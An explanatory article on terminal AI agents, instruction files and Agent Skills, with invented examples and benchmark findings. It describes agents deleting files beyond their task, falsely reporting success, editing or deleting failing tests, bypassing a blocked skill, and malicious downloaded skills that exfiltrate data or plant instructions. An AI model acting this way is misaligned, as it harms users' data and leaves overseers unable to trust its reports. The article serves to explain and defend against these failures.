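# AI agents that run terminal commands from written playbooks, and why they go wrong

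## How a language model runs commands on a computer

A terminal agent is a language model that works on a computer by issuing typed commands. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, such as "fix the failing test" or "sort these invoices by month". The model proposes one command at a time and receives the result before proposing the next. Many users also supply a playbook, which is text that tells the agent in advance how to do a particular kind of task.

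The model's commands go to a shell, the program behind a terminal window. A shell reads a typed line such as `ls`, which lists files, then starts the program of that name and prints its output. It runs under a user's account, with that account's rights. If the user can delete a folder, or open the company database without typing a password again, so can any command in that user's shell. The operating system does not check whether a person or a model wrote the command. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the AI company's terminal agent, says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

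The design dates to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a language model alternated between writing a thought, taking an action and observing the result. The actions could do little harm because the model only looked things up in Wikipedia, played text games and shopped in a simulated web store. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) applied the same loop to a Linux shell and used it to repair real bugs in Python projects. With GPT-4 Turbo, it solved 12.47% of 2,294 problems, against 3.8% for the best earlier system, which could not run anything. At the time, the agent did worse with a bare shell. On a subset of 300 problems, it solved 18% with purpose-built commands for searching and editing, and 11% with the shell alone.

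Better models have since removed most of that handicap. The same team now distributes *mini-swe-agent*, an agent of about 100 lines of code whose only tool is the shell. Its PyPI listing gives a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a different selection of such problems. The commercial terminal agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex CLI (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google) date from 2025, and OpenHands is an open-source counterpart. Their makers present them as programming tools first, but *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested all four on 87 tasks that also covered natural science, finance, office work and media production.

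### The loop

A language model only produces text. As Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a page for developers, has it, "Claude doesn't run commands itself" (Bash is a common shell). The program that does the running is the harness, and Claude Code and Codex CLI are both harnesses. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes OpenAI's version in detail, and the others work in much the same way:

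1. The harness assembles a text for the model. It contains general instructions, a description of each available tool, the current folder and the user's request.
2. The model replies either with a message for the user or with a request to use a tool. A request for the shell tool contains the command as text, and it can also name a folder to run it in and a time limit.
3. The harness passes the command to the shell, which runs it with the user's rights unless a sandbox (an enclosed environment) restricts it.
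4. The harness adds the command's output, including any error message, to the text and sends the whole text to the model again.
5. When the model replies without requesting a tool, the loop ends and the user sees the message.

A harness can also put a person or an automatic rule between the second step and the third.

The text that the model receives at each step is its context. Yao and colleagues write the context at step *t* as *cₜ* = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), where each *a* is an action and each *o* an observation. The agent chooses its next action using only this context and what the model learned in training. A file's contents are not in the context until a command prints them.

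A long task can fill the context window, which is the maximum length of the context. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in answer to one message. When the window fills, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. Claude Code writes a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in it. A rule that the user typed at the start ("leave the billing folder alone") can therefore drop out of the context after some hours of work, while the shell's permissions stay the same. The output of a single command can also be too long, so by default Claude Code reads back at most 30,000 characters of it, according to Anthropic's tool reference.

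Harnesses also differ in what carries over from one command to the next. Claude Code starts a separate process for each command, so a change of folder usually carries over but a variable does not. The tool Anthropic offers to developers keeps one shell open, so both carry over. If a model treats one harness like the other, an otherwise correct command can run with the wrong settings.

### A failing test, from request to report

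The example below is invented. A small Python project for a shop has a file of price calculations, `prices.py`, and four tests, each of which calls a function and compares the result with an expected value. One test fails, and the user asks the agent to fix it. In this example, the model "knows" what is in its context and "assumes" anything else its next step depends on. Lines that begin with a dollar sign are commands, and the rest is output, slightly shortened.

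```
$ pytest -q --tb=no
.F..                                   [100%]
FAILED test_prices.py::test_discount - assert 55 == 60
1 failed, 3 passed in 0.02s
```

The program `pytest` runs the tests. Its output gives the model the name of the failing test and shows a result of 55 instead of the expected 60. The model has not yet read any of the project's code. It treats this as the failure the user meant, which is fairly safe when only one test fails but would be less safe if eleven did.

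```
$ cat prices.py && grep -A 1 "def test_discount" test_prices.py
def discounted(price, percent):
    return price - percent

def with_tax(price, rate):
    return price * (1 + rate)
def test_discount():
    assert discounted(80, 25) == 60
```

`cat` prints a file, `grep` picks out matching lines, and `&&` runs the second command if the first succeeded. The output shows that the function subtracts 25 from 80, whereas 25 percent off would give 60. The model treats the function as wrong and the test as right. The name `percent` supports this, but tests are sometimes wrong too.

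```
$ grep -rn "discounted(" .
./prices.py:1:def discounted(price, percent):
./test_prices.py:4:    assert discounted(80, 25) == 60
./checkout.py:12:    total = discounted(total, voucher)
```

This command searches the whole project for uses of the function. The output shows that the checkout depends on it. The one line from `checkout.py` doesn't show whether `voucher` holds a percentage or a sum of money, but the rest of the file probably would. Suppose the model doesn't read the rest and assumes a percentage.

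```
$ sed -i 's|price - percent|price * (1 - percent / 100)|' prices.py
```

`sed` replaces one piece of text in the file with another, and it prints nothing whether or not it finds the text to replace. Yang and colleagues had their harness show the model the line "Your command ran successfully and did not produce any output" whenever a command printed nothing. That line would appear in both cases and shows only that the command ended without an error, but the model proceeds as if the file has changed.

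```
$ pytest -q --tb=no
....                                   [100%]
4 passed in 0.02s
```

The passing test confirms that assumption, since it could hardly pass otherwise. In a closing message, the model reports that the function had subtracted the percentage as if it were an amount, that the calculation is now correct, and that all four tests pass. It doesn't request another tool, so the loop ends.

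Anthropic lists nearly the same sequence for this kind of request: run the tests, read the error, search, read, edit, run the tests again. But the loop does not require the final test run, and the harness would have accepted the same closing message straight after the silent edit. The guess about the voucher is also still untested, because none of the four tests covers the checkout. If `voucher` holds a sum of money, a customer with a €5 voucher and an €80 basket would have paid €75 before the edit but would pay €76 after it.

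### Why a shell reaches further than other tools

The agent could have made the same repair with a narrower tool. Claude Code includes a file editor that replaces one string with another. According to Anthropic, the old text must match the file exactly, including spaces, and must occur only once unless the model asks to replace every occurrence. In many cases the model must also have read the file first. If the model guesses the file's contents wrong, the editor therefore returns an error, whereas `sed` does not. A single-purpose function is narrower still. One tool in Bolin's example returns weather alerts for a US state, and about the worst a model can do with it is request alerts for the wrong state.

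A shell accepts any line of text, and it lets commands feed one another. Anthropic gives this as a common pattern:

```
find . -name "*.py" | xargs grep "pattern"
```

In the command `find . -name "*.py" | xargs grep "pattern"`, the first half lists every Python file in the current folder and its subfolders. The vertical bar passes that list to the second half, which searches each file for the word "pattern". Replacing `grep "pattern"` with `rm` makes the command delete the files instead. An agent with a shell can therefore delete all the Python files in a project without anyone having built a tool for it.

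Commands can also start other programs, including ones the agent has just written. In another of Anthropic's examples, the model installs a package, writes a short script that fetches a joke from a website, and runs it with `python fetch_joke.py`. Someone who sees only that command can't tell what it will do, because the instructions are in the file. The same is true of `pytest` in the shop example, which ran whatever code the project's tests contained.

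Claude Code saves a copy of a file before its editor changes it, so that the user can go back. According to Anthropic's page on these checkpoints, they don't cover changes that shell commands make to files, so a checkpoint can't undo the repair if the agent made it with `sed` instead of the editor. Checkpoints also don't cover remote systems such as databases or deployments. Version control, which stores successive states of a project, can bring back deleted files if someone stored them there before the agent started.

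Being able to run such a wide range of commands is most of what makes these agents useful. The PyPI package mini-swe-agent has no special tool for submitting a change to a project because, its developers explain, the model can work out the commands itself. Anthropic's developer tool cannot run graphical programs or commands that wait for someone to type something, such as a password, but these limits have little to do with how much damage a command can cause.

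### Four kinds of failure

In the simplest case, the agent cannot do the task. It may never find the bug, or the tests may need a program that the account isn't allowed to install. When Yao and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from their 2022 agent, they attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. Current models are far stronger, but they still fail at some tasks. If the agent reports that it failed, the user loses little besides time.

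An agent may instead be capable of the work but follow the wrong procedure. Suppose the shop generates `prices.py` from a template at every release. The repair above would then last only until the next release, because the agent should have repaired the template. General skill in Python doesn't reveal a local custom like that, so somebody has to write it down or the agent has to look for it. Written instructions can also cause this failure. When Li and colleagues had agents write their own instructions and then work from them, the agents passed fewer tasks in all three set-ups than they did with no instructions. Sometimes the instructions were, in the researchers' phrase, "confidently wrong", and sometimes the agent never found them.

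In a third kind of failure, the agent completes the task but also does something the user didn't allow. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a casual request to tidy up a folder of five files. Two of the files are trash. A third, `.env.old`, looks like trash but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands each received the request, and three of the four deleted the password file. A task's scope is the set of actions the user's request allows, openly or by implication. Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if it falls outside that scope and either changes something or reads something sensitive, so looking through a user's private keys can count even if no files change. They treat overeagerness as a problem of authorization, separate from ability, and point out that a benchmark that only checks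 whether the task was done would pass an overeager run. They also cite real losses, including more than 1,200 records that an agent from the software company Replit destroyed in 2025.

Finally, the agent may report a success that did not happen. If the `sed` command had contained an extra space, the file would have stayed the same, and the model could still have written that the calculation was now correct. The closing message ends the loop whether or not it is true. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent stops work on an ordinary request when the model judges that it has finished, and hands back "something it believes works". More subtly, the agent may edit the test so that it expects 55. All four tests then pass, and a message that mentions only the tests is accurate, but the discount is still wrong.

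One run can combine several of these. An agent that cannot fix the function may delete the failing test without being asked, and then report that every test passes.

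## How a playbook reaches the agent and steers its commands

A playbook helps the agent only once it is in the context. It can be an instruction file, which the harness loads at the start of every session, or a skill, which the harness loads only when a task seems to call for it.

### Instruction files

An instruction file is a plain text file in the project's folder that contains standing rules. Claude Code's version is called CLAUDE.md, and most other agents use AGENTS.md. For the shop, one line could be "`prices.py` comes from a template. Edit the template instead." Anthropic advises limiting these files to facts that matter in every session, such as build commands and naming conventions, and moving multi-step procedures into a skill.

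OpenAI released AGENTS.md in August 2025 and later gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after shared formats for agents. By OpenAI's count, more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks have adopted it, including Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and VS Code. That shows how easy the format is to adopt, but not how well it works. Griffiths (2026) concedes in *Measuring AGENTS.md*, published on the foundation's own site, that "adoption isn't evidence".

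Claude Code collects every CLAUDE.md in the folder where the user starts it and in the folders above. It joins them into one text, with the file nearest the starting folder last. It adds a subfolder's CLAUDE.md when the agent opens a file in that subfolder. No CLAUDE.md overrides another, and Anthropic warns that the model may follow either one if two conflict.

Recent versions of Claude Code also read AGENTS.md, but by default only if they find no CLAUDE.md in the current folder or above it. A CLAUDE.local.md, which holds private notes, also stops them from reading AGENTS.md. So if a team keeps its rules in AGENTS.md and one member adds a CLAUDE.local.md with a few personal preferences, that member's agent works without the team's rules. The command `/memory` lists the files that Claude Code has loaded.

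Instructions in a file are more likely to last through a long session than instructions typed in the conversation. When Claude Code's context fills up and is replaced with a summary, Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk and adds it back to the context. A rule such as "leave the billing folder alone" is therefore less likely to be lost if it is in that file.

### Skills and their three stages of loading

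A skill is a folder that contains a file named SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts and reference files. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and published it as an open standard on 18 December. The programmer Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified".

SKILL.md opens with a header between two lines of three hyphens. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires two fields in it: a name of up to 64 characters, and a description of up to 1,024 characters that covers what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow in ordinary text, in whatever form the author likes. An agent loads all this in three stages:

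1. At startup, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the context.
2. When the model judges that a task matches a description, it requests the skill, and the full text of SKILL.md enters the context. Users can also start a skill themselves by typing its name.
3. SKILL.md can point to further files in the folder. The model opens a reference file if the task needs it. It can also run a bundled script, in which case the script's output enters the context but the script's text does not.

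Anthropic illustrates this with a skill for PDF documents. Its instructions for filling in forms are in a separate file, `forms.md`, which the model reads only when there is a form to fill in. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts a form's fields, so the model can get them without loading the script or the PDF.

Until the second stage, the model can judge a skill only by its description. The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description, because it names neither the tasks nor the words a user might type. A syntax error in the header leaves the skill with no description at all, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, a guide to Claude Code's version of the format. The user can still start the skill by name, but the model has nothing to match a request against.

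A good description doesn't always get an agent to use a skill. Li and colleagues found that agents reliably used skills in some harnesses, but in others they acknowledged a skill's content and then proceeded without it.

### What staged loading saves

Harness makers measure context in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads, which average about four characters in English. In a large sample of public skills, Li and colleagues found a median SKILL.md of 4.8 kilobytes, or about 1,200 tokens. The specification puts a name and description at about 100 tokens. For a user with 100 skills installed and a task that needs one of them, the sums are:

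```
everything loaded at startup:  100 × 1,200         = 120,000 tokens
staged loading:                100 × 100 + 1,200   =  11,200 tokens
```

Staged loading saves 108,800 tokens, or about 91%, so the skills take up less than 6% of a 200,000-token context window instead of 60%.

Both inputs are rough estimates. A name and description of the maximum length would take about 270 tokens, which would reduce the saving to 76%. But a quarter of the SKILL.md files in the sample were larger than 9.2 kilobytes, and a few were far larger, so 100 skills picked at random would probably total more than 120,000 tokens.

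Claude Code also limits the list of names and descriptions to 1% of the context window unless the user raises the limit. In a 200,000-token window, that is roughly 2,000 tokens, enough for fewer than 20 descriptions of 100 tokens each. When the list is too long, Claude Code keeps every name but drops descriptions, starting with the least-used skills. If the shop changes its database only twice a year, the skill for that job would be among the first to lose its description, and the model would have to recognise it from its name alone.

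### Which products support skills

Li and colleagues ran the same skills in Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. A developer's unofficial list from January 2026, *List of AI agents and coding agents that support Agent Skills 20260114*, also includes Cursor, VS Code, GitHub Copilot and about a dozen others. The Agent Skills standard's website has a current list, *Client Showcase*.

A skill can behave differently in different products that support the format. The standard defines six header fields, and Claude Code accepts 14 more. One of those 14, `disable-model-invocation`, stops the model from starting a skill on its own, which is useful for a skill that publishes a website. The standard doesn't require other products to honour this field.

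### From a request to commands: a database migration

A migration is a change to the structure of a database, such as a new column in a table. In this invented example, the shop keeps its live data in a single file, `shop.db`, and its developers have written a skill for migrations. This is the SKILL.md:

```
---
name: shop-migration
description: Changes the structure of the shop's database. Use when
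  a request needs a new, renamed or removed table or column.
---

1. Write the change as a new SQL file in migrations/, with the next
   free number. Existing orders must stay valid.
2. Rehearse it with scripts/rehearse.sh, giving the file's path.
   The script prints the number of orders before and after.
3. If the two numbers differ, stop and ask the user.
4. Never run the file on shop.db. A person does that.

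To rename or remove a column, read references/removals.md first.
```

The name and description come to about 30 tokens. SQL is the language in which people and programs give orders to a database. The script in the second step has six lines:

```
#!/bin/sh
set -e
sqlite3 shop.db ".backup rehearsal.db"
sqlite3 rehearsal.db "SELECT count(*) FROM orders"
sqlite3 -bail rehearsal.db < "$1"
sqlite3 rehearsal.db "SELECT count(*) FROM orders"
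```

It copies the live database to `rehearsal.db`, counts the orders in the copy, applies the new SQL file to the copy and counts again. The line `set -e` makes it stop at the first error.

The user types, "We need to store a gift note with each order." The agent then runs these commands (`cat` stands in for whatever method the harness uses to load a skill):

```
$ cat .claude/skills/shop-migration/SKILL.md
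(the text above)

$ ls migrations
0001_start.sql
0002_vouchers.sql

$ echo "ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN gift_note TEXT;" > migrations/0003_gift_note.sql

$ sh .claude/skills/shop-migration/scripts/rehearse.sh migrations/0003_gift_note.sql
1930
1930
```

The user didn't mention a table or a column, so the model had to work out that storing a note requires a new column before it could see that the skill applied. It then had to decide what "existing orders must stay valid" meant for this change. It chose a column that stays blank for old orders, but a column with default text would also have met this requirement. It left `removals.md` unopened because the request didn't involve removing anything. The script appears in the context only as the command and the two numbers.

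| Part of the work | What settles it |
| - | - |
| Whether the skill applies | The model, from the description |
| The SQL in the new file | The model, from the request and step 1 |
| Which database the rehearsal uses | The script |
| What the rehearsal counts | The script |
| Whether to go on after the rehearsal | The model, from step 3 |
| Whether to leave `shop.db` alone | The model, from step 4 |

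Code is the better choice for the steps in the script because, as Anthropic notes, it does the same thing every time. If the model typed the rehearsal commands itself, it might forget to count the orders first or mistype the name of the copy. But the agent could still skip the script or edit it before running it. The SQL file could also contain a line that opens `shop.db` by name, which the script would run.

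Claude Code can also run a command itself instead of relying on the model to do it. If a skill contains an exclamation mark followed by a command in backquotes, the harness runs the command before the model sees the skill and replaces it with the output. If the command were `ls migrations`, the model would receive the list of existing files as part of the playbook and could not skip that check. If the command fails, Claude Code abandons the skill, and the model receives none of its text.

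### A written sentence and an enforced rule

Step 4 protects the live data, and it is only a sentence. It reaches the model as text, alongside the user's messages and the output of earlier commands, and the model weighs it against all of them. Suppose the user comes back an hour later and writes, "Customers are complaining, please get gift notes working right away." The model might take that as permission and request this command:

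```
$ sqlite3 shop.db < migrations/0003_gift_note.sql
```

By default, neither the harness nor the shell connects the command with step 4. If the account can write to `shop.db` and nobody has restricted the command, it runs.

The same applies to instruction files. Claude Code passes CLAUDE.md to the model as a user message, and Anthropic says there is "no guarantee of strict compliance", particularly with vague or conflicting instructions. Agents have also disobeyed clear instructions.

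An enforced rule works outside the context. If a different account owned `shop.db` and the agent's account could only read it, the command above would end with the error "attempt to write a readonly database", whatever the model had concluded from the user's message. The rehearsal would still work because it only reads the live file. (An account that can write to the folder might still delete or replace the file, so the owner would have to protect the folder as well.)

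Harnesses can enforce rules too. Claude Code can deny particular commands through its settings, and it supports hooks, small programs that the harness runs at fixed moments, such as before every file edit. Anthropic recommends a hook for any rule that must hold every time.

A skill's author can define a hook in the header of SKILL.md, but the hook takes effect only when a person or the model starts the skill. If the model fails to identify that the gift note needs a migration, and so doesn't start the migration skill, that skill's hook won't protect the database.

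Some sentences in a playbook can't be turned into enforced rules. File permissions can protect `shop.db`, but they can't enforce "existing orders must stay valid", because that depends on what the change is for. Most of a playbook therefore has to remain text, but the few sentences whose violation would do lasting damage are worth enforcing separately.

A single feature can combine an enforced block with a written instruction. When the model tries to start a skill marked `disable-model-invocation`, Claude Code blocks the attempt and, according to Anthropic, instructs the model not to carry out the same steps some other way. That instruction isn't enforced, so a model that has already seen the steps for publishing the website could still type them into the shell one by one, unless another rule stopped it.

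### The "allowed-tools" field

Another optional header field, `allowed-tools`, lists tools that Claude Code can run without asking the user for approval. Every other tool remains available under the usual settings. An author who writes `allowed-tools: Read` might wrongly believe that the skill can then only read files.

The harness acts on the field whatever the model decides, as it does with enforced rules. But the field removes a check, whereas a rule against writing to `shop.db` would add one. The approval lasts until the user's next message, although the skill's text stays in the context after that. A rule in the user's settings that denies a command, or requires asking the user first, still takes precedence.

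The field is marked experimental in the Agent Skills standard, and support for it may vary between products. Willison named it as one of the standard's under-specified parts. Claude Code has a separate field, `disallowed-tools`, that does take tools away until the user's next message, but it isn't part of the standard. Claude Code ignores any field name it doesn't recognise and reports no error, so `disallowed_tools`, with an underscore, would restrict nothing.

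### Playbooks written by strangers

Most people who use skills will eventually install someone else's. In a snapshot from spring 2026, Li and colleagues counted 2,014,000 public skills, about 1.77 million from online marketplaces and 235,000 from GitHub and similar sources. An earlier snapshot, from January, contained 37,000. The researchers removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, so the number of distinct skills is probably lower. The large supply is also weak evidence of quality, since the skills that raised pass rates in their benchmark were curated.

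A script in a downloaded skill runs with the user's rights, like any other command in their shell. If a stranger had written `rehearse.sh` and added a line that sent the customer table to a website, the model would still have received the same two numbers, 1930 and 1930. A script can run without its text entering the context, so the model may have no chance to detect what the script does. Plain text can also do harm, because a model may mistake text in any file it reads for instructions.

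Users don't always install a skill knowingly. Claude Code loads skills from the `.claude/skills` folder of any project the user opens, including one just downloaded. Anthropic warns that a skill can give itself broad access through its `allowed-tools` field, and that Claude Code can apply the field even in a folder the user has never marked as trusted. This matters most for commands that the harness runs when someone or the model starts the skill, before the model receives the skill's instructions. Such a command normally needs approval under the user's permission rules, but `allowed-tools` can supply it, so a downloaded skill can contain both a command and the approval to run it.

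Anthropic recommends installing skills only from trusted sources and reading the contents of any others thoroughly first. For a skill that will run in Claude Code, that means looking at:

- the header of SKILL.md, especially `allowed-tools` and any hooks
- commands in the text that follow an exclamation mark, because the harness runs them itself
- every script, and every package that a script installs or relies on
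- other bundled files, including images
- any instruction or code that connects to an outside address

Reading a typical skill takes a few minutes. The median skill in the snapshot, with all its files, was 7.2 kilobytes, about the length of a two-page letter. The largest exceeded 1.6 gigabytes, too much for anyone to inspect by reading. An organisation that doesn't want to rely on each employee to read skills can set Claude Code to ignore the `allowed-tools` field in personal and project skills, and to replace the exclamation-mark commands with a notice instead of running them.

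Reviewing a skill doesn't cover later changes to it. Claude Code watches its skill folders and picks up a changed SKILL.md during a session, so an update from the skill's author can take effect before anyone has read it. If installed skills are kept under version control, users can see which lines an update changed.

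## Writing a playbook and testing whether it helps

A playbook takes time to write and takes up part of the context, and a bad one can spoil a run that would otherwise have gone well. To find out whether a playbook helps, a tester can give the agent the same task twice from the same starting files, with and without the playbook. Several teams have run large paired tests. Some found a large gain and others found almost none, and this seems to be mostly because they chose different playbooks and tasks.

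### Carefully chosen skills

The largest gain was on SkillsBench, the benchmark by Li and colleagues. Most of its 87 tasks would take a specialist between one and four hours. Each task comes with skills that describe how to do that type of work. The organisers rejected skills that contained file names, numbers or commands from the solution. The task instructions never mentioned the skills, so the agent had to find them. After each run, a test script (the verifier) checked whether the agent had passed.

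The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and harness. Each attempted every task three times with skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. Every combination improved, but the gains varied widely. In OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained 4.1 points and GLM 5.1 gained 25.7.

Gains in points are hard to compare when the starting points differ, because an agent that already passes 90% of the tasks can't gain 20 points. Li and colleagues therefore also give the normalized gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that the skills achieved:

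```
normalized gain = (rate with skills - rate without) / (100% - rate without)
```

Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 passed 46.8% of the tasks without skills and 66.5% with them, so its normalized gain is:

```
(66.5 - 46.8) / (100 - 46.8) = 19.7 / 53.2 = 37%
```

MiniMax M2.7, a weaker model, gained nearly as many points (16.8). But it started from 18.1% and had more room to improve, so its normalized gain is only 20.5%. The average over all 18 combinations is 25.5%.

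Skills helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and least in mathematics (9.7) and software engineering (11.6). Li and colleagues think this is because models learn much more about programming in training than about specialised scientific work. In one task, agents had to identify the river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised a statistical method and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the US Geological Survey's method and the functions that carry it out, they passed 68.5% of the time.

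The gain from skills also depended on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but only 11.1 in OpenHands. Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands opened a skill in only 141 of 261 runs and passed 68.7% of those. It passed about 34% of the other 120, almost the same as its rate when it had no skills (33.8%). Some of the gap between the two groups of runs may come from the tasks, since the model may have opened skills more readily on tasks that suited it.

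SkillsBench measures how much good skills help on tasks that need them. It rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and it used skills from the top quarter of its own quality scale. These skills averaged 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. An average skill will probably help less on an average task.

### Length, number and tasks that got worse

Li and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the number of skills provided and by the total length of the SKILL.md files. The normalized gains in the last column are calculated from the two pass rates.

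| Skills supplied with the task | Tasks | Without | With | Gain (points) | Normalized gain |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| One | 23 | 32.2% | 50.2% | 18.0 | 27% |
| Two or three | 43 | 34.4% | 53.4% | 19.0 | 29% |
| Four or more | 21 | 34.8% | 44.9% | 10.1 | 15% |
| Shortest quarter | 22 | 37.6% | 56.6% | 19.0 | 30% |
| Second quarter | 22 | 19.8% | 41.2% | 21.5 | 27% |
| Longer than the median | 38 | 39.3% | 53.8% | 14.5 | 24% |
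| Longest 5% | 5 | 39.3% | 40.0% | 0.7 | 1% |

The longest skills helped very little, though only five tasks had skills that long. The table compares different tasks, and those with long skills may be harder to help with, so it doesn't prove that shortening a skill would improve it. Still, short skills also take up less of the context, so there is little reason to write a long one.

On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents passed less often with skills, by at most 7.4 points. Each task had 54 runs with skills and 54 without, so even the largest drop is a difference of four runs and could easily be chance. The records of those runs are more informative than the pass rates. In a task about adaptive cruise control, the skill pointed agents towards a heavy optimization method that could keep them from using a simpler one. In an exam timetabling task, agents followed a general recipe instead of the direct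 programming they would otherwise have used. In a task involving the intrusion detector Suricata, the skill required a tool that the agents couldn't debug. Li and colleagues trace all three problems to skills that prescribed one correct method without giving its limits or an easier alternative.

Agents did worse still with skills they had written themselves. In this version of the test, one session wrote the skills, with instructions not to solve the task, and a fresh session then attempted the task with them. Pass rates were lower than with no skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Code, 11.3 for Codex and 11.5 for Gemini CLI.

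Bad instructions explain only part of this loss. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the researchers examined, the agent never looked at the new skills in the second session. In Claude Code, both sessions shared one run, and in one case writing the skills used up the run before the agent had produced anything for the task itself. In one task where the agent did use its skill, the skill gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, and the answer was wrong by a factor of a thousand. That error is disputable, because Li and colleagues later changed the verifier to accept answers based on millimetres.

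### What a skill changes in a run

Playbooks can also be distilled from records of earlier runs. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents given cleaned records, agents given a skill distilled from the same records, and agents given neither. In 528 matched comparisons, agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with the skill, 55.9% with the records and 59.1% with neither.

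Agents given skills did about 6 points better than agents given the records (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.4), although both contained the same experience. The records included failed attempts and long detours, and agents given them ran out of time in 10.6% of runs, compared with 4.4% for agents given skills. Agents given skills did less than 3 points better than agents given neither.

That small average combines very different cases, because the researchers varied how many of the five source runs had succeeded. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, Codex passed 59.4% without skills. It passed 75.5% with skills drawn from five successful runs and 51.6% with skills drawn from five failures. Results also depended on whether the skill's creator knew which runs had succeeded. With skills drawn from three successes and two failures, Gemini CLI passed 74.6% of the same tasks when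 the creator knew and 40.0% when it didn't. The agents apparently used each skill on the task it came from, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks.

A short plan written without trying the tasks did not help. On 26 of these tasks, Gemini CLI passed 50.0% with no help and 47.7% with a plan based only on the task's instructions. With a skill drawn from successful runs, it passed 79.2%. This may also help explain the poor results of the self-written skills in SkillsBench, because the agents had to write them before trying the task.

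Jiang and colleagues had a language model compare the runs and classify what each skill had contributed. In 65.7% of the runs with skills, the skill made the agent's procedure steadier by giving it an order of steps, a choice of tools or a list of things to check. The skill mainly supplied a fact that the agent lacked in only 4.5% of these runs. With skills, failures in setting up the software fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%, and wrongly formatted output fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Errors in the underlying method hardly changed (8.3% to 7.4%).

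Procedure and knowledge overlap. A model may well know the Geological Survey's method but not think to use it, in which case the flood skill provided both. A person checked the categories of success and failure, but the 65.7% and 4.5% depend on a model's judgement of each run.

In 10.0% of the runs with skills, the agent ignored the guidance or misapplied it, for example by following a sensible step mechanically, missing a condition or keeping an assumption that no longer held. The model that classified the runs also gave this label to 0.8% of the runs without a skill, presumably by mistake, so the 10.0% is approximate.

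### Choosing from a large collection

Most users have many skills installed, but a given task needs few of them. Jiang and colleagues tested how the extra skills affect an agent by mixing the right skills for each SkillsBench task with unneeded ones, in collections of 5 to 100. The agent could open any of them while it worked. The share of opened skills that were right for the task fell from 29.6% in collections of 5 to 3.3% in collections of 100. Yet the share of tasks solved barely changed, and if anything rose slightly, from 36.4% to 39.3%.

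Part of the fall happens simply because larger collections contain more wrong skills to open. If a collection contains one right skill, an agent that opens everything scores 20% with 5 skills and 1% with 100. Agents that opened wrong skills also didn't always miss the right ones. In collections of 100, they still opened between 54% and 74% of the right skills, along with many others.

So agents can open a lot of irrelevant skills without solving fewer tasks. The right skill may still make a difference, because the experiment only compared collections of different sizes, and the skills may have helped very little in any of them. Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 36% to 39% of the tasks whatever the size of the collection. In the runs by Li and colleagues, the same combination passed 36.0% with no skills and 60.8% with only the right ones. The two experiments differ in their details,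 but the comparison hints that even a few irrelevant skills may remove most of the benefit.

The pass rate also doesn't show how much text an agent loads to find the right skill. When 3.3% of the skills it opens are right, it opens about 30 for every right one. If they are of typical length, they add about 36,000 tokens of instructions to the context.

In a separate test, the agents named the skills they would use but didn't do the task. Similarity between skills caused more trouble than the number of skills. The agents' choices were correct 53% of the time in a collection of only 5 skills when the unneeded ones resembled the right one, compared with 78% in a collection of 100 when they were clearly different. If the shop has three skills for changing the database, its developers would do better to merge them, or to state in each description how that skill differs from the others, than to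 delete unrelated skills.

### Studies that found little or no gain

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 programming skills from a public marketplace. For each skill, a language model wrote ten tasks that called for it, set in a real software project. Four combinations of model and harness did each task once with the skill and once without. Each attempt's score was the share of the verifier's checks it passed. Skills raised the score from 76.6% to 76.9%, and the two scores were identical in 69% of the 3,920 pairs.

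Four skills helped by a statistically significant amount, two did significant harm, and the other 92 had no detectable effect. At the 5% threshold that Han and colleagues used, about five out of 98 skills with no effect could look significant by chance, so most of the six significant results are weak evidence. Two of the six are harder to dismiss because the effect was large and went in the same direction in all four combinations.

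The most helpful skill, on a library called Viper that reads a program's settings, added 17.7 points. Without the skill, half of the runs didn't use Viper, and agents often wrote their own settings reader, which passed their own tests but failed the verifier's. With the skill, all 40 runs used Viper. The tasks favoured the skill because the model had written them from it, so they expected Viper. The most harmful skill, on a style of Python programming called asyncio, subtracted 17.0 points.

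In another case, a relevant skill led the agent to put files in the wrong place. The task asked for four automation files in a folder called `ci/`. The skill contained a template for almost exactly this kind of file, but the template's first line gave the location as `.github/workflows/`. Without the skill, Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 put the files in the right folder and passed all 16 checks. With the skill, it used the template's location instead of the user's and failed 14 checks. Missing or misplaced files accounted for a third of the pairs in which a skill lowered the score by 50 points or more.

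Test results from one harness may also be a poor predictor of results in another. When Kimi K2.6 ran in both Codex and Claude Code, 40 of the 98 skills appeared to help in one and hurt in the other. Han and colleagues ran each task only once in each condition, so much of this difference is probably noise.

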